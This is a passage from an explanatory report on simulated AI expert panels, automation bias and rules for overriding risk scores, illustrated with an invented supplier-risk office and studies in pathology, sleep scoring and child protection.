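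Speed and Metwally ran two panels of six on how to train recreational athletes. The running panel agreed on 132 of 143 statements (92%). The counts in the strength panel's categories of agreement add up to 159, the total number of statements, so it apparently agreed on all of them, although the paper also mentions statements without consensus. Agreement on 94 of them was "conditional", meaning that the ratings varied but the facilitator judged the reasons compatible. Most of that panel's consensus therefore depended on how one person interpreted the comments.

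A panel of six can still collect arguments well. In these tests, the facilitator stopped finding new kinds of reasoning before reaching the sixth expert. But if one in five qualified people knows of a particular objection, six people chosen at random will all miss it 26% of the time ($0.8^6$), and if only one in ten knows of it, they will all miss it 53% of the time. Six ratings are also too few to measure agreement finely. One person's rating can decide whether consensus counts as "strong", since five out of six (83%) can qualify but four out of six (67%) cannot. Speed and Metwally did not run a comparison panel without Gemini, so their claim that it helped the experts cover the material faster is untested. Google funded the study and employed both Speed and Metwally.

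Gemini's answers may be most useful for challenging the experts. Its ratings differed from the strength panel's on only 4 statements, but they were neutral less often than the running experts' ratings, and its answers were more definite about matters such as how long a long run should be. An expert who has to explain why a confident, well-sourced answer is wrong will often state a condition she had taken for granted. She should give her own rating before seeing the model's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence it.

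A facilitator can also ask a model only for objections. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest using language models to search an argument for weaknesses, then having people from inside and outside the organisation challenge it. In the port study, one objection might be that all seven experts wrote about strikes and none about storms. This use is fairly safe because the experts can dismiss a bad objection in a minute. People can also do this job, as when Murray and colleagues had skilled forecasters question their experts about their reasons during the discussion.

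### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The organisation SaferAI turned to simulated experts because it needed thousands of estimates. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, its researchers and their partners built nine risk models. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. One risk model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, along with ranges and reasons.

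The researchers then wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and ran all five on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt supplied a baseline value for each factor and told the model to break the problem into steps, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and then give a final estimate. The researchers used a single round because a second had made little difference to quality in early trials. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

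On the risk model that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies its factors, so these gaps compound. If three quantities are each half of the human experts' estimates, the total is an eighth of theirs. In places, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

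Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but some of the simulated estimates were wrong by their own logic. The researchers had specified that an AI able to do a harder task could also do all the easier ones, so the estimated risk should never fall as the tasks get harder. Sometimes it did. The model may have been responding to how relevant each task was, or the human experts may have avoided the mistake because they saw all the tasks at once. (They made other mistakes. One gave a figure of a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it.)

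The simulated experts also varied less among themselves. As the questions moved to AI abilities that nobody had yet observed, the human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes, but the simulated experts did not. This can bias the average as well as the range. Suppose a closure of the invented office's port would cost €300,000 nine times out of ten and €2.3 million the tenth time, an average of €500,000. A simulated panel that put the cost between €300,000 and €400,000, with an average of €350,000, would have a higher typical figure but a lower average. Extra stock that costs €30,000 and averts half the loss would then seem worth buying only if the chance of closure were above 17%, when the correct threshold is 12%. In several of SaferAI's risk models, narrow ranges of this kind pushed the average of a factor below its baseline, though the written reasons mostly described little or no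 change. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions whose answers they could check. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report, so the two studies are not fully independent. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the full procedure, a single model simulates the facilitator and five experts, who go through the usual Delphi rounds. The result is the mean of the experts' final estimates, or the median if the estimates are very uneven. People only write the question and supply the evidence.

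To test the estimates against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used the published success rates of AI agents on three sets of security tasks. In a leave-one-out test, they hid each success rate in turn and asked a panel to estimate it from the other rates and descriptions of the agents. They used only the first round of estimates. For the two main models, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other rates would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

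The panels were probably not just remembering the results. On the one set of tasks old enough for the models to have seen, their errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the rates without any other information.

The high correlations are partly due to easy distinctions, though. One of the three sets contained three kinds of task, and the agents did much better on some kinds than on others. Predicting from the kind of task alone gave a correlation of 0.79. The panels reached at least 0.95 on this set overall, but only 0.71 on average within each kind. Similarly, a model might correctly rate suppliers in a war zone as riskier than suppliers in Switzerland and still be poor at ranking the Swiss ones.

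Lorenz and Fritz also removed evidence, since a sound estimate should get worse without it. When they hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlations within each kind of task fell from 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92 to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40. Negative correlations are to be expected from a panel that estimates near the average. Hiding a high rate lowers the average of those that remain, so the estimate is lowest when the true rate is highest. The estimates passed the test of removing evidence, but most of the improvement came from the agents' identities, and descriptions of the tasks alone hardly helped. The panels therefore seem to have relied heavily on what the models had already learned about those agents. A small family supplier is more like an anonymous agent than a large port is, because models can't learn about it from years of news coverage.

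### Repeating three human studies

Most risk questions have no known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz also gave simulated panels the questions from three human studies. One was the malware study in which two human panels had differed by 16.6 points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the higher of the two by 5.0 points on average, and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. The GPT-5.1 panel was therefore at least 11.6 points from the other human panel, and nobody knows which panel was right. On one exercise, the simulated panels estimated 51 to 61% and the human panels 30 to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the exercise was technically easier than its official difficulty suggested.

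Another was SaferAI's study, with the same nine experts. The simulated panels again came close to the experts on probabilities but not on counts. For one count with a baseline of 10, the final medians at the highest level of AI ability were 30 for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. In SaferAI's own comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give lower quantities than these experts. The direction of the error depends on the model, so an office can't correct for a general bias of language models. Reading the reasons would not have helped here either, because both simulated panels mentioned the same limits, such as law enforcement, about equally often, yet their medians differed more than sixfold.

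The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels had medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. Lorenz and Fritz then added observations made after the original study and ran the GPT-5.1 panel again, and its medians fell by 11 to 28%. Being able to update a finished study is an advantage, because the original experts would be hard to bring together again. But only a few years of new observations lowered the median for the year 2300 from 1,178 to 941 mm. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a change of this size was justified, and a panel can overreact to new evidence.

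Repeating the questions from SaferAI's study took about 11 minutes with either model. It cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1.

### A question that eight of ten simulated experts misread

While repeating SaferAI's study, Lorenz and Fritz found a large gap between the human and simulated experts on a question about the average ransom. The information sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The wording allowed two readings. The human experts estimated the payment in cases where the victim pays, as the researchers had intended. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts started instead from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average if victims who pay nothing are included.

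The simulated experts run on GPT-5.1 included the calculation in their written reasons, which revealed the cause. Those run on Opus 4.1 mentioned only things like "modest increases", and the $165,000 appeared only in the reasoning text the model produced before its answer. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask explicitly for the payment when a victim pays, and ran both panels again. At the lowest level of AI ability, all ten first estimates were now within 6% of $550,000.

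Feedback made the original mistake worse. One of the Opus 4.1 experts had understood the question as intended and estimated $575,000. The summary gave the panel's average as $254,000 and described one expert as notably higher. In the next round, that expert lowered its estimate to $275,000 on the grounds that it had been an outlier. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably included the chance of payment in theirs. A facilitator, human or not, should therefore report how each expert understood the question as well as how far apart the estimates are.

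Lorenz and Fritz noticed the gap because they had a human panel to compare with. An office without such a panel would have seen eight of ten simulated experts, run on models from two companies, agree on the wrong quantity.

### Narrow ranges and shared errors

Using different personas added little diversity to the panels. On the questions from SaferAI's study, simulated experts with different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while those with the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points and the gap between models to 4.4. The feedback consisted of the panel's own numbers and arguments, so the experts became more alike without receiving any new facts about the world.

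Suppose the invented office asks five simulated experts about the port and gets 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10%. It repeats the exercise with another company's model and gets 13, 14, 14, 14 and 15%. The answers within each panel are so close that its estimate looks almost certain. But the office should buy extra stock only if the estimate is above 12%, so the choice of model would determine whether it buys.

Adding more personas would not help much. If every expert's errors have the same variance and any two experts' errors correlate at $\rho$, averaging $n$ experts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

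$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the errors of seven human experts correlate at 0.3 and those of fifty simulated experts correlate at 0.9. The seven then provide as much information as 2.5 independent experts, and the fifty as much as 1.1. A high correlation is likely when all fifty run on the same model. Using several models should lower it, though perhaps not by much, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

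The simulated experts' own ranges are not a reliable guide to uncertainty. In the leave-one-out tests, they contained the true value in 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals, and consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

False precision does the most harm where a decision requires very high confidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues took a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and asked 50 simulated experts how likely each of eight objections was to hold. The experts ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Over ten runs, the average probability was between 62% and 73% for seven objections and 19% for the other, with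 standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. This consistency, which the researchers count as an advantage, shows only that the same model gives similar answers each time. Their method also gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds, whether or not those answers were right.

They had first tried the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the method works for judging objections to a safety case, which have no recorded outcomes.

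Barrett and colleagues also examined a small part of the safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. They calculated that 95% confidence in that part would require 99.3% confidence in each component ($0.993^7 \approx 0.95$). If the right figure for each component were 95%, confidence in that part would be only 70%. A simulated panel with average errors of 4 to 6 points, like those in the leave-one-out tests, could easily give one figure when the other was right. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for claims about the future.

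### Checks before relying on simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Some worried that simulated experts are new and lack validation, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether they could work, because few people understand both AI and the risk in question.

Results for one model may not hold for the next. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 are no longer the latest models. The newest ones that Lorenz and Fritz tested, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well in the leave-one-out tests, but the comparisons with human experts used only GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Llama 4 Maverick was clearly worse on one set of tasks, with a correlation of 0.74. Newer models may well be more accurate, but an office should test the model it plans to use, and test it again after each change of version. It could do the following:

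1. Run a leave-one-out test on similar questions. The office could collect the number of closure days at 20 ports, from a period after the model's training data ended, and hide one port at a time. If the panel does no better than the average of the other ports, the office should use the average.
2. Count how often the ranges contain the truth. If they are supposed to do so 80% of the time, there is only about a 3% chance that 12 or fewer of 20 will. The office can then widen the ranges by a fixed factor and test them on new questions.
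3. Change the evidence. The estimate should fall if the briefing reports a wage deal and stay the same if the documents merely come in a different order. A 14-day closure should never get a higher probability than a 7-day one.
4. Make each simulated expert restate the question and show its calculation before it answers. If the restatements differ, the office should reword the question and start again.
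5. Use models from at least two companies, report their results separately and keep the first-round estimates. If the models fall on different sides of the threshold for a decision, people should look at the question.
6. Ask a few human experts to answer a sample of the questions without seeing the simulated answers. Quantities and events outside past experience deserve the largest share of the sample, because simulated and human experts differed most on those.

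If the office depends on 40 ports, it could run simulated panels on all of them for perhaps $100, at the prices in Lorenz and Fritz's study. It could then save its human panel for the ports where the estimate is near the threshold or a closure would be ruinous. It should also give the human panel a few ports chosen at random, as it does with the suppliers that the scoring model clears.

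## Showing experts the algorithm's output

When an analyst in the invented office opens one of the 400 files above 1%, the software can show her the model's probability immediately or hide it until she has entered her own estimate. Either way, seeing the same number will probably bring the analysts' estimates closer together. If the office measures only agreement, it can't tell whether the estimates also become more accurate.

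### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose two analysts answer the same yes-or-no questions about suppliers. Each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 72.25% of the files (0.85 × 0.85) and both are wrong on 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15), so they agree on 74.5%. If both start copying an AI that is right 80% of the time, they will agree on every file, but their accuracy will fall to 80%. If each instead copies the AI on a random half of the files, agreement rises from 74.5% to 79% and accuracy falls from 85% to 82.5%.

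When analysts copy the AI, the office also loses the disagreements that point to mistakes. Two independent analysts disagree on about 255 files in 1,000, and a colleague can review those. They make the same mistake, which nobody notices, on only about 23 files, compared with 200 when both copy the AI.

The effect is just as misleading when experts give estimates on a scale. The five analysts put a supplier's risk at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20% when the true figure was 10%. If each moves halfway towards a model score of 6%, their estimates become 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13%, and the mean squared error falls from 36 to 9. If the score is 30% because the software has attached the wrong accounts, their estimates become 17, 19, 21, 23 and 25%, and the error rises to 129. The noise falls from 5.7 points to 2.8 in both cases, so a noise audit would show the same improvement whether the score had made the estimates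 better or worse. The office needs files with known outcomes to tell the difference.

### A trial in which both improved

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases in four tasks, such as telling benign from malignant tissue during an operation. Each pathologist read every case twice, once with the AI's answer and once without, in a random order and at least four weeks apart. With the AI, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) rose from 0.55 to 0.76 and accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%, while the median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points for junior pathologists and 4.4 for senior ones.

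The pathologists could have agreed more because they were right more often, or because they copied the same mistakes. A rough calculation favours the first explanation. When two readers are each right with probability $p$, their errors are unrelated and half the cases are "yes", the expected kappa is

$$\kappa = (2p-1)^2$$

For the two accuracies in the trial, this gives 0.44 and 0.70. The expected rise of about 0.25 is slightly more than the actual rise of 0.21, so the better accuracy is enough to explain the better agreement. (The real tasks were less tidy, and one had more than two possible answers.)

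But the pathologists could have gained more from the AI. It was right in 97.7% of the 5,264 assisted readings and wrong in only 120. The pathologists made about 440 errors in those readings, and in about 340 of these cases the AI had shown them the correct answer. This AI was unusually accurate, and it may do worse at other hospitals, since the trial took place at a single hospital that had also supplied some of the training slides.

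### When the AI has learned one standard

The gains were smaller for Leiby, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *iSight*. Their AI reads tissue that laboratories have stained to show where a protein is. Eight pathologists, from first-year residents to senior staff, judged the location, strength and quantity of the stain in 200 images. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own. On 100 images from a public collection, the Human Protein Atlas, average kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.70. The accuracy figures for these images were:

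| | Pathologists alone | After seeing the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 68% | 70% | 79% |
| Strength | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| Quantity | 52% | 56% | 68% |

Leiby and colleagues write in their discussion that people and AI together did better than either alone, but in their figures the AI alone did best on all three. On the other 100 images, from Stanford, kappa rose from 0.74 to 0.76, but those images had no reference answers, so nobody knows whether accuracy changed.

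Some of the AI's lead may come from using the atlas labels as the correct answers, because the AI had trained on more than ten million images from the same atlas. The pathologists' initial kappa of 0.70 on location implies that any two of them gave the same answer at least about 78% of the time, yet on average they matched the atlas only 68% of the time. They may have shared a convention that differs from the atlas's. Leiby and colleagues caution that the atlas labels may not be a gold standard.

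The study also had no group that took a second look without the AI, and people sometimes correct themselves when they reread a case. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) raises the same concern about an experiment in which radiologists saw an AI's output only on their second review of 50 cases.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested how much the reference matters. Eight professional scorers marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in patients' overnight recordings. They first worked alone, and their agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11). They then marked the same recordings again with an AI's suggestions.

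The researchers compared the marks with two standards. One was the hospital's own annotations, the kind that had trained the AI. The other was a consensus that they computed from the unaided marks of the eight scorers and the hospital's annotator. Their measure, F1, combines the share of true events that a scorer finds with the share of her marks that are true:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

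Here $TP$ is the number of correct marks, $FP$ the number of false ones and $FN$ the number of missed events. With the AI, the average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 when measured against the hospital's annotations, but stayed at 0.57 when measured against the consensus.

The hospital's annotator marked 160 arousals in the two recordings, while the consensus contained only 76. The average scorer marked about 47 more arousals after seeing the AI's suggestions than before. About 13 of these were correct and 34 false when judged against the consensus, compared with about 30 correct and 17 false when judged against the hospital's annotations. So the AI mostly moved the scorers towards one hospital's habit of marking many arousals, which improves their scoring only if that habit is right.

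The consensus isn't neutral either, because it includes each scorer's own unaided marks, which gives the unaided scores an advantage. An office would also lack a neutral benchmark if it trained its model on a senior analyst's past ratings and then used those ratings to judge whether the model helps her colleagues. And with only eight scorers, the study could have missed a small gain.

These three studies involved 24 medical readers, and all used expert labels or diagnoses as the correct answers. A supplier's failure can be checked with less reliance on expert judgment, but it is harder to predict. Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied a task closer to risk assessment in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't,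 but worse than the score alone. Seeing the score also led them to give higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The participants were not judges, so the experiment provides little evidence about trained assessors, but it shows that people may respond differently to the same kind of score depending on whom it describes.

### When many offices use one model

Suppose ten manufacturers buy from the same supplier, and each has a 5% chance of failing to notice that the supplier's accounts are false. If they use different methods and their errors are unrelated, it is practically impossible for all ten to miss it. If they all use the same model and their analysts follow it, there is a 5% chance that all ten will miss it. Each manufacturer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none would see the difference in its own results. But when the shared model fails,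 all ten lose the same parts at the same time and compete for replacements.

The opposite error, refusing a sound supplier, harms the supplier. A supplier that one manufacturer wrongly refuses can normally sell to the other nine, but if all ten use the same model, they may all refuse it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model of firms hiring from the same pool of candidates to show that the firms' decisions can be worse overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method any one of them would use alone.

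Outside companies supply most of the AI that British financial firms use for risk and compliance, so some of those firms may well have the same model. Analysts can protect against the model's errors if they bring their own evidence and judgement, but much less so if they see its score first and adjust it slightly. A firm also can't treat another firm's agreement as a second opinion until it knows whose model the other firm uses.

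### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it to be wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists received 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and to 45% even for the most experienced.

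A more recent trial of this kind, by Guo and colleagues, used real AI errors. The pathologists also read each case unaided, which shows how they would have answered without the AI. In the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologist gave the same wrong answer 93 times (77.5%). This figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of those 93 readings the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI. The AI failed mostly on cases that people found hard too, so its errors and the pathologists' were far from independent.

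The other 12 were changes from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Guo and colleagues divide them by all 5,264 assisted readings and get 0.2%. For an office that wants its analysts to catch the model's errors, a better comparison is with the cases where the pathologist's own answer was right. At most 39 of the 120 readings were such cases, so the pathologists gave up a right answer in at least 31% of them. This is a small sample, and some people would have changed their minds between two readings anyway. Still, the 0.2% rate is low largely because the AI was so rarely wrong, and an office with a weaker model shouldn't expect it.

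Anchoring is more general, since a number can shift an analyst's estimate towards it even if she doesn't accept it. Her own first answer can also be an anchor. Leiby and colleagues think this is one reason their pathologists made so little use of a more accurate AI. When the pathologists disagreed with the AI about the atlas images, they took its answer in 34% of cases on location, 28% on strength and 21% on quantity.

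For numerical estimates, an office can measure how far the score moves each analyst:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{score} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If an analyst says 10%, sees a score of 4% and settles on 8%, $w$ is one third. In the earlier example, the analyst's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, the model's have a standard deviation of 4, and the two are unrelated. If she always moves a third of the way to the model's score, her final errors have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. That is slightly worse than the model alone, and she would get 3.6 by moving halfway. The best value of $w$ in this example is about 0.7.

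No single value of $w$ suits every file. An analyst who knows about an unpaid driver has good reason to stay near her own estimate, while one who has seen only the accounts given to the model does not. Setting $w$ as a target would therefore be a mistake, but the office can use it to find analysts who always adopt the model's estimate or never change their own.

### Judging first or seeing the score first

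The office can calculate $w$ only if the analyst records an estimate before she sees the score. If she sees the score first, a final answer of 4% could mean that she reached the same conclusion or that she didn't think about it. Judging first also preserves the independent estimates needed for averaging. However, it takes longer, and people may cling to their first estimates.

Kraft and colleagues had the same eight scorers work in four ways. Some sessions began with the AI's suggestions, while others began with a pass by the scorer alone. The suggestions were either plain or came with explanations and confidence figures. Against the hospital's annotations, the results were:

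| Arrangement | F1, scorers with AI | F1, AI alone | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI from the start, plain | 0.58 | 0.74 | 18 minutes |
| AI from the start, explained | 0.54 | 0.64 | 36 minutes |
| Alone first, then AI, plain | 0.52 | 0.75 | 38 minutes |
| Alone first, then AI, explained | 0.59 | 0.66 | 66 minutes |

The researchers favour the last arrangement. They divide the scorers' F1 by the AI's own, and by that ratio explained suggestions beat plain ones by about 30% when scorers had worked alone first. The undivided F1 scores show less benefit, at 0.59 for the slowest arrangement and 0.58 for the fastest. But scorers who worked alone first came closer to the total number of arousals, which matters more for diagnosis. Scorers undercounted arousals by 14% on average when they saw explained suggestions after a first pass, and by 43% when they had plain suggestions from the start.

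However, all eight scorers worked on the same recording within each arrangement, and each arrangement used a different patient's recording. Differences between the rows could therefore be due to the patients. The study is good evidence that working alone first takes longer, since it took about twice as long, but weak evidence about which order is more accurate.

It also shows how people can save time when the AI goes first. One scorer looked only at the places the AI had marked, accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes. Because the AI did well on that recording, the scorer's total was the most accurate of the eight. But this scorer couldn't have found any event the AI had missed, just as an analyst who reads only the documents the model flags can't find the ones it should have flagged.

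Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start, though one called it "somewhat tempting for newcomers". An office may be able to afford the slower order. In the invented office, reviewing 400 suppliers costs €80,000 a year, and doubling the review time would add another €80,000. The 47 failures expected among those suppliers would cost €2.35 million, so the extra time would cover its cost if it raised the share of losses averted from 40% to about 43.4%. The added time would probably be much less than that, because experts can enter a probability before reading a score without going through the file twice.

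### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations reliably make people like a system more. Kraft and colleagues' scorers rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 out of 10 when its suggestions came without explanations and 8.8 when they came with them. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. The scorer whose marks agreed least with the consensus thought the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but 62% of the AI's marks matched the hospital's annotations and 35% matched the consensus.

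All eight said that they understood the explanations completely. But the explanations showed that the AI relied most on breathing and pulse, while the clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. One scorer did notice that the AI used very different data from what an evaluator normally looks at. Explanations can help people who are reviewing the model, even if they don't help with the case at hand. The head of purchasing in the invented office, for example, would want to know if its model relied mostly on the supplier's postcode.

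Explanations of individual cases may make wrong answers more convincing. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One highlighted the relevant part of the image, and the other showed similar past cases. When the AI was right, physicians answered correctly 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with past cases. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the inner workings of a model that priced flats were worse at spotting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to read.

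A more promising option is to show experts the algorithm's evidence without its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant, on sentences where the AI was less confident and clearly less accurate than they were. They relied on the AI too much when they saw its label, explanation and confidence, and more appropriately when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found. For files that the model handles badly, such as those of start-ups, the invented office could give the analyst the court filings and records of late deliveries that the software has collected, but no probability. This should take little extra time, since she needs those documents anyway.

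There is little evidence that showing people an AI's confidence helps them judge when to defer to it. Kraft and colleagues showed confidence together with explanations, so the study can't separate their effects. In the experiment with statements from Wikipedia, overall accuracy was almost the same whether or not people saw the AI's probability on the cases it had passed to them. Guo and colleagues showed pathologists the AI's answers and recommend testing whether calibrated confidence would help them resist the wrong ones. A risk score is already a probability, but an analyst can't tell from it how much evidence it is based on. "3%, from 400 similar suppliers" deserves more weight than "3%, from six", and the extra words take a few seconds to read.

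### Making people ask, wait or think

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to slow people down in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 online participants made choices about healthier meals with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked for it, some had to give their own answer before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

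For 400 files, a wait of 30 seconds would add three hours and 20 minutes of work a year. Showing the score on request takes only a click, but the analysts who most need the score may be too sure of themselves to ask for it. A prompt can also make analysts think, for example by asking them to write down one fact that would make the score too low. At five minutes a file, this would take 33 hours a year, so it makes more sense for files on makers of brake parts than for files on sellers of paper clips. Since the experiment used short tasks and lay people, it can't show whether professionals would still think about the prompt after a few hundred files or would start pasting in the same sentence.

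Even a good display may weaken experts' own skills over time, which a single session can't reveal. Margondai and colleagues discuss an observational study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. They may have lost some skill, but the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly. An earlier trial of the same kind of assistance had found no improvement in detection.

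The evidence for lost skill is therefore weak, but protecting against it takes little effort. The office could choose 40 of the 400 files at random and hide the score on each until the analyst has made a provisional decision, then show it before the decision takes effect. This would keep the analysts in practice and let the office regularly compare unaided judgements with assisted ones.

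## Setting rules for overriding a score

The invented office's software recommends refusing any supplier with a score above 12%. A new supplier saves the manufacturer about €6,000 compared with the next-best source, and a failure costs €50,000, so accepting one pays only if its probability of failure is below 12% (6,000 / 50,000). An analyst who accepts a supplier at 15%, or refuses one at 3%, overrides the recommendation. The office has to decide when analysts may override it and what they must do first.

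### The broken leg

The classic argument for overrides comes from Paul Meehl, the psychologist who compared clinicians with formulas. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, that news should override the equation. The equation may be sound, but broken legs are too rare to be included in it.

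Meehl thought this kind of case was special because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, the fact nearly settles the question, and it takes no doubtful theory to see why. By the same standard, an analyst could override a supplier's score of 3% if its only furnace burned down yesterday, but not because of a bad feeling about the managing director.

Most facts fall somewhere in between, and Bayes' rule shows how much they should change a score $p$:

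$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{fails})}{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{survives})}$$

Suppose an analyst learns that a supplier has just won a large long-term contract, and that such contracts are a third as common among suppliers that go on to fail as among those that survive. If the supplier's score was a 15% probability of failure, the contract lowers it to 5.6% and she should accept the supplier, but a score of 40% would fall only to 18%, and she should not. The further a score is from the cutoff for acceptance, the stronger the evidence needed to override it. The evidence must also not already be in the model's data. If the contract appears in the accounts that the model used, she is counting it twice.

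People who can override a score freely tend to do it too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Even perceptive experts can do this. Suppose 20 of the office's 400 files contain a decisive fact, and the analysts recognise it in 16 of them but also think they see one in 38 of the other 380. They will override 54 scores, 38 of them without good reason. Different analysts will also see different exceptions, so the decision will again depend partly on who gets the file.

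### Five possible rules

| Rule | In the invented office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | The analyst decides and nobody asks why | Brings noise back and leaves nothing to learn from |
| Recorded reason | She first names the fact and its source | People may paste in stock phrases |
| Limited adjustment | She may move the score by up to 5 points | Leaves no room for a real broken leg |
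| Second reviewer | A colleague has to agree | Takes time, and the colleague may just wave it through |
| Mandatory escalation | Set kinds of case go to the head of purchasing | Misses cases that nobody thought to list |

People are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' test results and let them choose whether to use a model. Only 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about 70% when they could, even if only by 2 percentile points. Small adjustments also can't do much damage. But one would only raise the supplier with the burned furnace from 3% to 8%, which is still below the threshold, so the office would need another rule for facts like the burned furnace.

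A second reviewer can remove many bad overrides. If a colleague reads the 54 files without knowing what the first analyst decided, and is equally accurate, she should confirm about 13 of the 16 good overrides and only 4 of the 38 bad ones. The reviews would cost €10,800 at €200 each. In practice she would confirm more of the bad ones, because a fact that misled one analyst is likely to mislead another.

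Any rule that makes overriding harder also makes following the score more attractive. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can perhaps point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. An analyst who has to explain herself only when she disagrees with the score has a similar reason to agree with it. The office could reduce this pressure by asking for a one-line reason for every decision near 12%, whether or not the analyst follows the score.

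### Child-protection hotlines

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a second-reviewer rule in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave staff a score from 1 to 20 and labelled investigation "mandatory" for the families at highest risk. Staff could decline to investigate those families only if a supervisor approved.

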